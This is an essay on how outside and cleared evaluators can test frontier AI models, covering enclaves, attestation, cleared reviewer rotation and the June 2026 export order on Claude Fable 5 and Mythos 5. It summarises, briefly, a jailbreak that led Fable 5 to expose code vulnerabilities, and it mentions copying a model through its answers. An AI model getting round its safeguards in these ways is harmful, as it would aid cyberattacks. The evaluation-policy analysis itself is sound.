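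Even so, the public learned more through this arrangement than Anthropic had chosen to disclose. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's August report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the private and public versions. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but its private central estimate was just below a doubling, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. Outsiders learned of the difference because someone independent had read both versions and was free to mention it.

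### The RUSI taskforce's matrix

METR negotiates its terms with each company, and there is no common standard for such access. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce to work towards one. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports the results, which draw on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Google supported the project, though the paper notes that its views may not be Google's.

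Its central matrix rates how much different kinds of access contribute to different kinds of security risk. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table gives the ratings most relevant to a reading room, with a dash where the matrix has none.

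| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Put questions to the model | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Inspect the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |

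Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and they rest on expert judgment and published incidents rather than on counts of failures during evaluations. But they suggest that reading carries a different kind of risk from using a model. The main danger with test results is that somebody exposes them by accident, and a room that no document leaves is a good defence against that. The room does little to stop an evaluator who is putting questions to a model from finding a way past the safeguards, which is the main danger in that kind of work.

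The dashes in the last column deserve some scepticism, because a reader who has seen the results still knows them even if the company cancels the reader's password on the day the review ends.

The taskforce also proposes controls for each risk. It suggests environments that nothing can leave, logs of each session and security screening for evaluators to guard against theft. It also suggests credentials that expire automatically and a checklist for people who leave, so that access doesn't outlast permission. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data and to tell the developer about dangerous dual-use capabilities within a fixed number of hours. Developers would be responsible for all the technical controls and would share responsibility for nearly everything else with the evaluators.

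The paper covers only closed models and evaluators outside government, so it doesn't deal with classified testing. It also focuses mostly on what evaluators might do to developers. The matrix has no category for the risk that a developer could see an evaluator's private test and train its next model to pass it. Google's funding is relevant because a developer would naturally worry more about its own secrets, but nothing in the paper shows that the funding shaped the matrix.

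### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave lets a tester run a private test on a developer's private model without either side seeing the other's material. The enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The tester sends in the test, the developer sends in the model, and only the outputs that both sides agreed on come out.

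Each side needs to know what software is in the enclave before sending anything. The chip therefore produces a signed record called an attestation, which contains a digital fingerprint of the software. If the fingerprint matches the version both sides approved, they encrypt their material so that only that enclave can open it.

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the procedure in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Each organisation prepared a mock version of its secret material. A researcher wrote the test code using the mocks, then submitted it with rules on who would receive the results. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The real material then went into the enclave over an encrypted channel, and the test ran. The researcher got the results, and the enclave shut down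 and erased what was left.

The "real" material was also a stand-in, with GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, replacing Anthropic's private models and five rows from a public biology dataset replacing the institute's confidential tests. Even so, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%, and people spent the rest writing the test and agreeing to run it. With real secrets, they would probably take much longer to agree.

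Google DeepMind ran a test with real secrets in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that the evaluators couldn't see the weights of a Gemini model and Google couldn't see the test prompts. Google couldn't see the model's responses either. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own unreleased prompts, and AVERI, an auditing institute, used prompts from the industry group MLCommons. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, is also collaborating with OpenMined to run evaluations on private material.

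Flash-Lite is a small model from a generation that Google had already replaced, so the company risked less than it would have with its best model. The enclave was also in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the hardware and the attestation to keep Google out of a machine it operated. Trask and colleagues point out that anyone can run the service that checks attestations, but users have to trust whoever does. An evaluator worried about Google would want someone else to run it.

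### What an attestation proves

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn such a test into public evidence. An enclave computes fingerprints of the model, the test code and the dataset, and signs a record that ties all three to the result. A public log stores the record. When the company later offers the model to users, a second enclave can check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint. If the company runs the released model in the second enclave and users check the record, it can't pass the test with one model and release another unnoticed.

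The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues was slow because it ran on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second from a small Llama model, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. At those speeds, a test needing a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and under an hour and a half on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of the GPU, but their prices are $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and 12 cents on the GPU, which is about 48 times as much. The 21.7 figure fits an ordinary processor without an enclave.

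They expected that GPUs with built-in enclaves could cut the overhead to about five times, and Trask and colleagues cite a performance loss of under 5% for such chips. Google's pilot used GPU enclaves, so speed is probably becoming a smaller obstacle than trust. Users have to trust that the manufacturer built the chip properly, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware would let users choose which attestation to trust, but it would also give attackers more targets, and breaking any one enclave would be enough to leak the secrets.

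An attestation proves that particular code, run on a particular model and dataset, gave a particular result, but not that the test was any good. The faulty scorer that read "1,500" as 1 would have received a valid attestation for its 51%. In the prototype, the model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, but 57.4% after the researchers excluded answers that the software couldn't parse, which implies that about a tenth of the answers were excluded. Someone has to decide whether those answers count as failures, because the enclave will certify the result either way.

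Elicitation has the same limit. If the tester used weak prompts or stopped the model too early, the low score is authentic but misleading. The *Attestable Audits* design releases only a single overall result, so nobody can check the transcripts for these problems. Letting the tester see the model's answers, as the Google pilot apparently did, makes them easier to find. But someone who collects enough answers can copy the model's abilities, and a developer that can't read the questions can't detect this. It would have to limit the number of questions in the code it approves.

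The two designs also differ in who inspects the test code. In OpenMined's pilot both organisations reviewed it, so only the data was secret. That may be too open for a classified test, because code that marks an answer can reveal what a good answer looks like. Schnabl and colleagues let the tester show the code only to a regulator, so the developer has to trust the regulator to notice code written to steal the model.

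An enclave might let the engineer work on tasks he could never see in a reading room. He could write the code using mocks and receive a single number at the end. As in a split pipeline, this is legal only if the output reveals no controlled content.

Classified tasks remain classified when encrypted, so an agency would have to approve the enclave for them as it would any other computer. The simplest arrangement may be to put the enclave on the agency's own closed network, where it would protect the company's model from the agency's staff. The company would then need to see the attestation before sending the key that decrypts its model, so the agency would have to let that short record leave a network designed to keep all data inside.

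## Does rotating cleared reviewers help?

A rotating cleared reviewer stays for months, long enough to regrade answers, read logs and argue with the people who wrote the tasks. A visitor who has only two days in a reading room can check very little of an assessment.

Rotation is meant to fix a weakness of small closed groups. In the fictional team, the analyst writes the controlled tasks, runs them and interprets the scores. If she is wrong about which step stops amateurs, the mistake affects all three jobs, and nobody else has seen enough to notice. A real agency would have more people, but they may all have read the same files. Engineers outside also keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities, which a closed team can easily miss.

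Scientists who do classified research can't make full use of ordinary peer review and publication, as the Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity* points out. In 2013 US intelligence agencies started a classified cybersecurity journal, which gives cleared researchers some of the benefits of peer review and publication but doesn't bring in anyone from outside the cleared community.

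### From nomination to return

Suppose the agency wants the virologist to check the analyst's work for eighteen months. An agency that picks its own checker may pick an agreeable one, so a scientific academy could nominate three candidates, whom the agency could reject only on security grounds. The virologist keeps her university job while she is being vetted.

Once cleared, the reviewer regrades a sample of answers without seeing the analyst's marks, reads transcripts of failed tasks and asks why each task is in the set. These checks would probably have caught the scorer that read "1,500" as 1. After each assessment, she writes down whether she accepts the finding and why. The agency should have to reply in writing, because otherwise it can ignore her judgement.

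A cleared reviewer's duty of secrecy continues for life after she returns to open research. If she has had access to intelligence sources and methods, she will also have agreed to prepublication review, which requires her to send the agency any writing that might draw on what she learned and wait for approval before she shows it to a publisher or an uncleared co-author. Courts enforce these agreements. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without review, although the government didn't claim in the case that the book contained secrets.

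The virologist could probably tell a conference that testers should read more failed transcripts, once an official had reviewed her slides, but she couldn't say that the agency's tasks were too easy if their difficulty was classified. These restrictions are a serious drawback for someone who publishes several papers a year on related subjects, and some good candidates will refuse the job because of them.

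Settling some unclassified wording before the reviewer's term starts would help. The agency could promise to publish whether the reviewer agreed with each finding, agreed with reservations or disagreed. METR's terms with Anthropic gave similar protection to METR's highest-level conclusions.

### Who checks NSA?

Under the June 2026 executive order, the NSA helps set the cyber threshold and then judges models by it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside party with the technical expertise to catch errors. For example, if the benchmark gives too much weight to an easy skill, the people who chose the weights will also be the ones reading the scores.

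Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy makes a related complaint in his comment for *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, published by Rosen and O’Brien. He sees no apparent role for independent evaluators in the benchmarking, and doubts that government testers alone can keep up with how many new models appear and how quickly.

The current arrangement has some advantages. The people who set a threshold know best what it was meant to measure, and adding assessors means more people know the classified tasks. The officials the director consults are a further check, though the order doesn't require any of them to rerun a test.

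The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as outside assessors. These are research organisations that universities or nonprofits run for the government under long-term agreements. The Federation suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the programme through which agencies approve cloud services after an outside assessor has tested them.

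These centres already have secure buildings and cleared technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers and have no stake in whether a particular model crosses the threshold.

The Federation concedes that another assessor would take extra time, but calls the amount manageable and doesn't estimate it in days. The amount depends on what the centre checks. It could spend three months examining the benchmark before any model arrives, without delaying a release. Checking the verdict on each model is harder to fit into the 30 days of early access. If the centre needed ten of those days to itself, NSA would lose a third of its testing time. The two could test in parallel, but then the developer would have to support two sets of testers at once.

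Independence is the weaker part of the proposal. The centres' working relationships with the deciding agencies, which the Federation counts as an advantage, are also a reason to doubt their independence. MITRE's centre, for instance, operates under an Air Force contract worth more than $5.1 billion in total, according to Defense Daily. EnvZone's *$583.9M Air Force Contract to MITRE for Federally Funded R&D Center Operations* (2025) records that the Air Force awarded it without competition. NSA is part of the same department as the Air Force and itself sponsors another of the four centres, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing.

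A centre like this might still tell the NSA that its benchmark is wrong. Federal rules require FFRDCs to be objective, and the Air Force has little reason to punish MITRE for embarrassing a different agency. I would trust these centres to check the AI companies' claims, but I would trust them somewhat less to check the Pentagon's.

The centres' assessors would also be permanent cleared staff, so appointing them would separate the judge from the standard-setter but might not bring in newer knowledge from the open field. Rotating reviewers hosted by NSA would bring in that knowledge but rely on NSA for access. A centre could instead host the rotating reviewers and give them closed computers outside NSA's control. MITRE has already provided this kind of support to JASON, a group of academics.

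### JASON and the plutonium reviews

No AI body has published results from rotating cleared reviewers, so the evidence has to come from other secret work. The best-known precedent is JASON, a group of scientists, mostly academics, who have advised the US government since around 1960, often on classified questions. It has about 70 members and meets at least four times a year, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a copy of a May 2026 Pentagon notice.

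JASON's members go back to open research after each session but don't rotate out after a fixed term, so the group is closer to a permanent outside panel than a rotating one. Physics Today's *Exploring JASON’s past, present, and future* (2011) reports that the biochemist Gerald Joyce had been a member for 14 years when he became its head in 2011.

JASON's reviews of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, left an unusually good public record. In the 2000s, two weapons laboratories were estimating how long the pits in American warheads would last, and Congress required an outside review. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the public version of JASON's report, describes briefings from July 2004 to June 2006. JASON judged the laboratories' method scientifically valid and found that most pit types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years.

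The laboratories also changed details of their research in response to JASON's recommendations. The most urgent recommendation was for further peer review, within weeks, of the estimates for several weapons, and the laboratories had largely finished this by the time the public report came out.

This is good evidence that part-time outsiders can influence classified work, although it comes from JASON's own account. It doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate, because nobody published a comparison with what the laboratories would have concluded alone. The review also took two years, whereas NSA has a month.

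Outsiders had less time for a later review. Congress asked for a new assessment that was too broad for JASON to complete in its 2019 summer session, so officials split it into two phases. The first phase produced a two-page assessment that called for the government to resume pit production "expeditiously". NNSA used it to help justify its production plans, according to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026).

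An outside panel can reach its own conclusion and still depend on its sponsor to publish it. JASON completed a full study in March 2026 and found that the plutonium was ageing slowly and that the changes did not call present weapons performance into question. But NNSA didn't release the summary until 7 August, and it has withheld the full report. Even the unclassified summary, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), is marked for NNSA and its contractors only.

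JASON has protected its independence mainly by choosing its own members, which has caused it trouble with the Pentagon. Around 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, told JASON to add three people. JASON replied that they didn't meet its criteria, and the relationship broke down for a time (Finkbeiner, 2011, *JASON past, present, and future*). In 2019 the Pentagon declined to renew its support (Aftergood, 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*).

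The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* describes how NNSA temporarily took over JASON's contract and Congress told the Pentagon to keep using the group. JASON survived because it had other supporters in government, which reviewers paid only by NSA might lack.

### Secondments and internal review

A secondment, in which someone leaves an outside employer to work in government for a fixed period, is closer to true rotation. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act already allows a university to lend a scientist to a federal agency for up to two years, and the agency can extend this to four.

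Outsiders on secondment can bring knowledge that a closed group lacks, as John Johnston of IBM did at Los Alamos. But that is an anecdote, and no public study appears to have tested whether secondees make classified assessments more accurate.

Recruitment can also be slow. The US Tech Force, a programme that brings technical staff into government, started in December 2025 and had taken on only ten people by June 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The programme was new and hires employees, not reviewers, so the figure is only a rough indication of how slow recruiting reviewers might be.

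The most relevant research on classified peer review concerns the US nuclear weapons laboratories. While the United States still tested nuclear weapons, the laboratories could find out whether a design worked by detonating it. After testing stopped, they had to rely much more on experts checking one another's work, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Testers of dangerous AI capabilities are in a similar position, since they can't check a score by carrying out a biological attack.

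The National Academies found that two of the three laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, had no written guidance for most reviews on when a review was necessary, how to conduct it, who should take part or what to do with the findings. The third, Sandia, had written useful guidance. If two laboratories with decades of experience left these questions open, a new AI programme could easily do the same. A reviewer who arrives for a year would then spend part of it working out what she is allowed to ask for.

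### How much of a one-year term is usable?

Vetting takes up much of a short appointment. According to ClearanceJobs, an initial Top Secret clearance for defence contractors takes an average of 243 days. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A reviewer who then serves a one-year term is involved for 608 days in total and can see classified material for 365 of them, or 60%.

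Official figures can make the wait for a clearance look shorter than it is. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, but this covers only the investigation and excludes the slowest 10% of cases. The Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026) gives 205 days for the whole process across government, again for the fastest 90%.

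Britain aims to complete 85% of DV cases within 95 days. When the National Audit Office published its *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*, the target had been missed since May 2021. In November 2025 a minister told Parliament that the vetting service was meeting its targets, but gave no figures when asked about the 95 days (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025). The British row in the table therefore shows the target rather than an average.

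| Vetting case | Wait in days | Usable share, one-year term | Usable share, five years | Usable share, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Top Secret, contractors' average | 243 | 60% | 88% | 94% |
| US Top Secret, fastest 90% across government | 205 | 64% | 90% | 95% |
| US Secret, contractors' average | 197 | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| UK DV, target | 95 | 79% | 95% | 97% |

These shares make short terms look better than they are, because a new reviewer also has to learn the closed systems. If that takes two months, the 60% falls to 50%. An eighteen-month term like the virologist's would raise the 60% to 69%, not counting time spent learning.

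The reviewer can keep doing her ordinary job while she waits for clearance, so the delay mostly hurts the agency. If the agency starts vetting a successor only when her term ends, the post is empty 40% of the time. To keep it filled, the agency has to start vetting about four months into each term. Rotation also adds another person with lifelong knowledge of the secrets every year, whereas a panel member who stays for ten years adds only one over that period.

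Members of a permanent panel are away from it for most of the year, so the panel is less useful than it looks in the table. JASON's summer session lasted six weeks in 2011, and Joyce named sporadic attendance as the group's biggest challenge. At six weeks a summer, someone who attended every year for ten years would work 60 weeks, slightly more than a full-time reviewer works in one year. Tests can also fall between meetings. If a panel holds three short meetings and one six-week session a year, a 30-day test that starts on a random date has about a 44% chance of overlapping with any of them.

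The panel's advantage is that its members stay current with open AI research, because they spend most of the year doing it. A full-time reviewer's knowledge of that research is a year old by the end of her term unless she keeps up in the evenings.

A pool of reviewers who stay cleared for about five years, and whom the agency calls in for a few weeks at a time, would have many of the advantages of both. In comments published with Rosen, Joe O'Brien proposes something close to this, a reserve corps of pre-cleared experts for emergencies. People who already have a clearance can transfer within the Defense Department in about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council, so a pool could respond during a 30-day test.

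Need-to-know rules make such a pool harder to set up, because a US agency can't clear forty scientists just in case it needs one of them. It would have to give them regular work, such as reviewing the benchmark every few months. This is also the work that doesn't have to be finished within 30 days.

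## What happens when the model itself is closed to foreign nationals?

A split pipeline assumes that only the test content is secret and that anyone may use the model. The fictional team's engineer can debug his harness on proxy tasks because he runs them on a commercial product. In June 2026 the US government closed two of the most capable commercial models to foreign nationals like him, so he couldn't legally have asked them even a harmless question.

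### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get an individual licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement is quoted in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

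Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence, without first making a public rule. The department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, outsiders knew its terms mainly from Anthropic, which wrote that the letter barred "any foreign national". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the legal definition is a little narrower. A green card would have exempted the engineer from the ban.

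It wouldn't have helped him in practice. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for every customer, although the letter did not demand a general shutdown. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex lists more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

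The second letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. As worded, it allowed a foreign engineer at Anthropic to use the version with fewer safeguards but not Fable 5, which had more. Four days later, on 30 June, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's first letter contained legal grounds but no facts. He cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about items that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

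*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller explanation from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a company trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and when Anthropic refused, the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

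Anthropic had itself argued that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought the company had given the government its legal case by advertising the danger (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. It involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and it had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic's own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic argued that developers probably can't prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying this standard to all of them would stop all new releases. It agreed that the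 government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies the trusted company as Amazon and also reports that, in tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

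These results are strong evidence that what Amazon extracted gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the same technique might have extracted from other code, which could be what worried officials. They also come from the company under investigation, and the government published no evidence of its own. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked to see the government's evidence and to know which outside evaluators had helped prepare it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

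Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. This gave the government a fix, but Anthropic still maintained that the flaw was minor.

### Weights, outputs or access

Lawyers disagreed about what the Commerce Department could control, and the answer determines which jobs a foreign engineer can still do. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, as opposed to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its source code. It had not treated remote use as an export either. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

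Commerce could answer that someone who asks a model enough questions can train a copy on its answers. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument would succeed, because people can also reverse-engineer source code from object code, and the deemed-export rule still exempts object code. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never decide the question.

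An order covering only the weights would hardly affect the engineer, because he uses the model through Anthropic's service. It would affect foreign staff at Anthropic who handle the weights, and Rozenshtein warns that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. If Commerce instead controlled dangerous outputs, such as attack code, the engineer could run harmless tasks but might need someone to check a transcript before he read it.

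The June order covered any access to the model. But according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, it did not stop an American from questioning the model and forwarding the answers to a foreigner.

In a classified test, the engineer may use the model but can't read the log. The June order would have reversed this if Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans. He couldn't have used the model, but the virologist could have run his harness on proxy tasks and sent him the full log, so he could see what went wrong. She has no clearance, but she wouldn't have needed one, because the order depended on nationality and residence. The engineer would have had to wait for her every time he changed a line of code. If the tasks had also been classified, he could neither have used the model nor read the log.

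### Did any evaluator lose access?

No public record appears to show an evaluator losing access to either model or pausing work because of the order. The UK AI Security Institute was an obvious candidate for this, since Anthropic would have needed a licence to give most of the institute's staff access. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had tested both models before their launch, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister also confirmed that the models were unavailable worldwide, but did not mention the institute losing access or stopping any work.

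Britain reportedly asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the clampdown restricted access for AI safety institutes outside the United States, but it doesn't name one or describe any interrupted work. Britain's institute, AISI, probably did lose access if it was still using the models in mid-June. It had access by 25 July at the latest, because its *Incident Report* describes tests on Mythos 5 that had begun by then. In September Anthropic reportedly declined to give AISI a later model, Mythos 5.1, though no order required Anthropic to withhold it.

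American government testers could keep working. CAISI tested the new classifier, which Anthropic trained while the controls were in force.

The order's timing probably reduced the harm to testing, because the evaluators had done their main work before the launch. The same order during a 30-day review would have done far more harm. Foreign staff at the named organisations waited 14 days for access to Mythos 5, nearly half the length of such a review.

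It also wasn't clear that the relaxation helped evaluators. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* separates access for governments, for independent evaluators and for defenders, who use models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic described the readmitted organisations as ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. An evaluator may have been among them, but it would still have had to check who counted as staff. The exemption covered foreign "employees", so a foreign expert grading answers on a freelance contract might still have been excluded.

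### Millions of customers, a few hundred staff

Anthropic shut everyone out because it had, in its words, "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Users don't state their nationality when they register, and they can disguise their location with a virtual private network. Checking identity documents wouldn't have solved the problem quickly either. Most US states' driving licences don't show citizenship, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out. Hundreds of people of different nationalities may also send requests through a single company account.

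An evaluation team is far easier to sort by nationality than a model's users. A check that is right 99% of the time would misclassify a million of 100 million users, but only about three of 300 staff, and the personnel office could correct those mistakes by looking at passports and residence permits. It could do this before any order arrived, but American law restricts discrimination by citizenship, so an employer needs advice on how to collect and use the records.

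Sorting staff doesn't help if the developer switches the model off for everyone. A team can then keep working only if the developer also gives approved testers access that doesn't depend on the public service.

### Preparing for another order

Most of the published advice came after the shutdown from law firms writing for business customers. Greenberg Traurig suggested working out which foreign nationals could use the models, directly or through other software, and keeping records of when access stopped and which model replaced the suspended one. HSF Kramer recommended reviewing access controls, supplier contracts and contingency plans. A divided team would also need to consider separate accounts for testers, a second model reserved for building tools, and licences obtained in advance, none of which either firm proposed.

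For each person, including contractors and visiting experts, the nationality record should list citizenships, residence status and the systems they can reach. If the engineer has set a harness to run on Fable 5 every night, removing his password won't stop it from running or from sending him the results.

Each tester therefore needs an individual account, and each automated job needs a named owner. An administrator with a current list could then close the right accounts within 90 minutes and leave the others open. Separate logs would let the team prove who had used the model. If all three members of the fictional team shared one account to access the model, they couldn't show that the engineer had stopped using it.

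The engineer would also need another model to build tools on, and Opus 4.8 remained available throughout June, so he could have used it to debug the file formats, the scorer and the error reports. But a stand-in model has the same weakness as a proxy task. If Fable 5 works for three hours on a task that Opus 4.8 abandons after ten minutes, a fault that appears only in the third hour will go unnoticed until an American colleague runs the real test.

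Substitution can also corrupt a score. Since Fable 5 returned, Opus 4.8 has answered the requests that Fable 5's classifier blocks, with a notice to the user. If a harness ignores these notices and the classifier diverts 20 of its 100 tasks, the score will combine results from two models and probably underestimate Fable 5. The harness should record which model answered each request and stop if the wrong model answers.

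Licences are the hardest part to arrange in advance, because the team can't apply for permission under a restriction that Commerce hasn't yet imposed. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the June letter required Anthropic itself to apply through the department's online portal. An evaluator could prepare the names, nationalities, duties and security arrangements beforehand, and its contract could require the developer to file them promptly. But the letter set no deadline for a decision, so even with a prompt application, the licence might arrive too late for a 30-day test.

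A standing exemption for named evaluators would be quicker. In the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. Their main concern is protecting British infrastructure, but such an agreement could also cover the UK AI Security Institute's staff. It would need to limit how suddenly the US government could withdraw access, because Lutnick's June exemption let him remove an organisation at any time.

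## Do divided teams judge risk less accurately?

A divided team will probably misjudge a model when the controlled evidence contradicts the open evidence, and will lose much less accuracy when the two agree. Most of the evidence for this comes from psychology experiments in which each person knew facts the others didn't and the group had to combine them. AI companies have written little about what their own staff can't judge, and one of the clearest statements on the subject is two years old.

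### What OpenAI could not assess

OpenAI used no US classified information or Restricted Data in the nuclear and radiological tests reported in its *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report on an early reasoning model. It warned that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development, and wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the Energy Department.

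OpenAI still tested a good deal using open material. Nine experts, screened by the company for industry and government experience, held 42 conversations with a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The final ratings were Low risk for 32 conversations and Medium for 10. A nuclear engineer at MIT also wrote two multiple-choice tests, and the released version scored 70% on the one that required expert knowledge. OpenAI concluded that the released version could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, and rated it Low. That version had refused every prompt the experts considered Medium or High, so the rating reflects the model's safeguards as well as its knowledge.

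Governments tend to classify what would help a weapon-builder most, so the steps that OpenAI couldn't assess are probably more dangerous than average. An uncleared team that covers seven steps out of ten may therefore have assessed much less than 70% of the danger.

OpenAI divides the subject differently in its later reports. The *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, still gave one combined rating for CBRN. By July 2025, the category in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* was "Biological and Chemical". The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has headings for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, but none for nuclear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, still lists radiological and nuclear risk.

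### Hidden profiles

OpenAI knew that it lacked some of the evidence. A team can also go wrong when its members have all the evidence between them.

Suppose the fictional team is judging a model's advice on five stages of a weapons project. The virologist sees that the advice is excellent on stage four and poor on the rest, so she thinks the model is mostly harmless. The analyst knows from classified files that only stage four has stopped amateurs, but she has seen just the model's low overall score, so she isn't worried either. Anyone who knew both facts would be alarmed. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile.

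In the classic experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked 57 groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The remaining points were neutral. In 18 groups, every student read all the points about all three candidates.

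In the other groups, each student read only part of the information. In one version, each student saw two of A's eight good points and all four of its bad points. They also saw all four of B's good points but only one of its bad points, so B looked better to most students. Each student had a different pair of A's good points, so a group could recover all eight if everyone mentioned their own two. In a second version, half of each group had information that favoured B and half had information that favoured C. Stasser and Titus hoped that the disagreement would make those groups compare their information more carefully.

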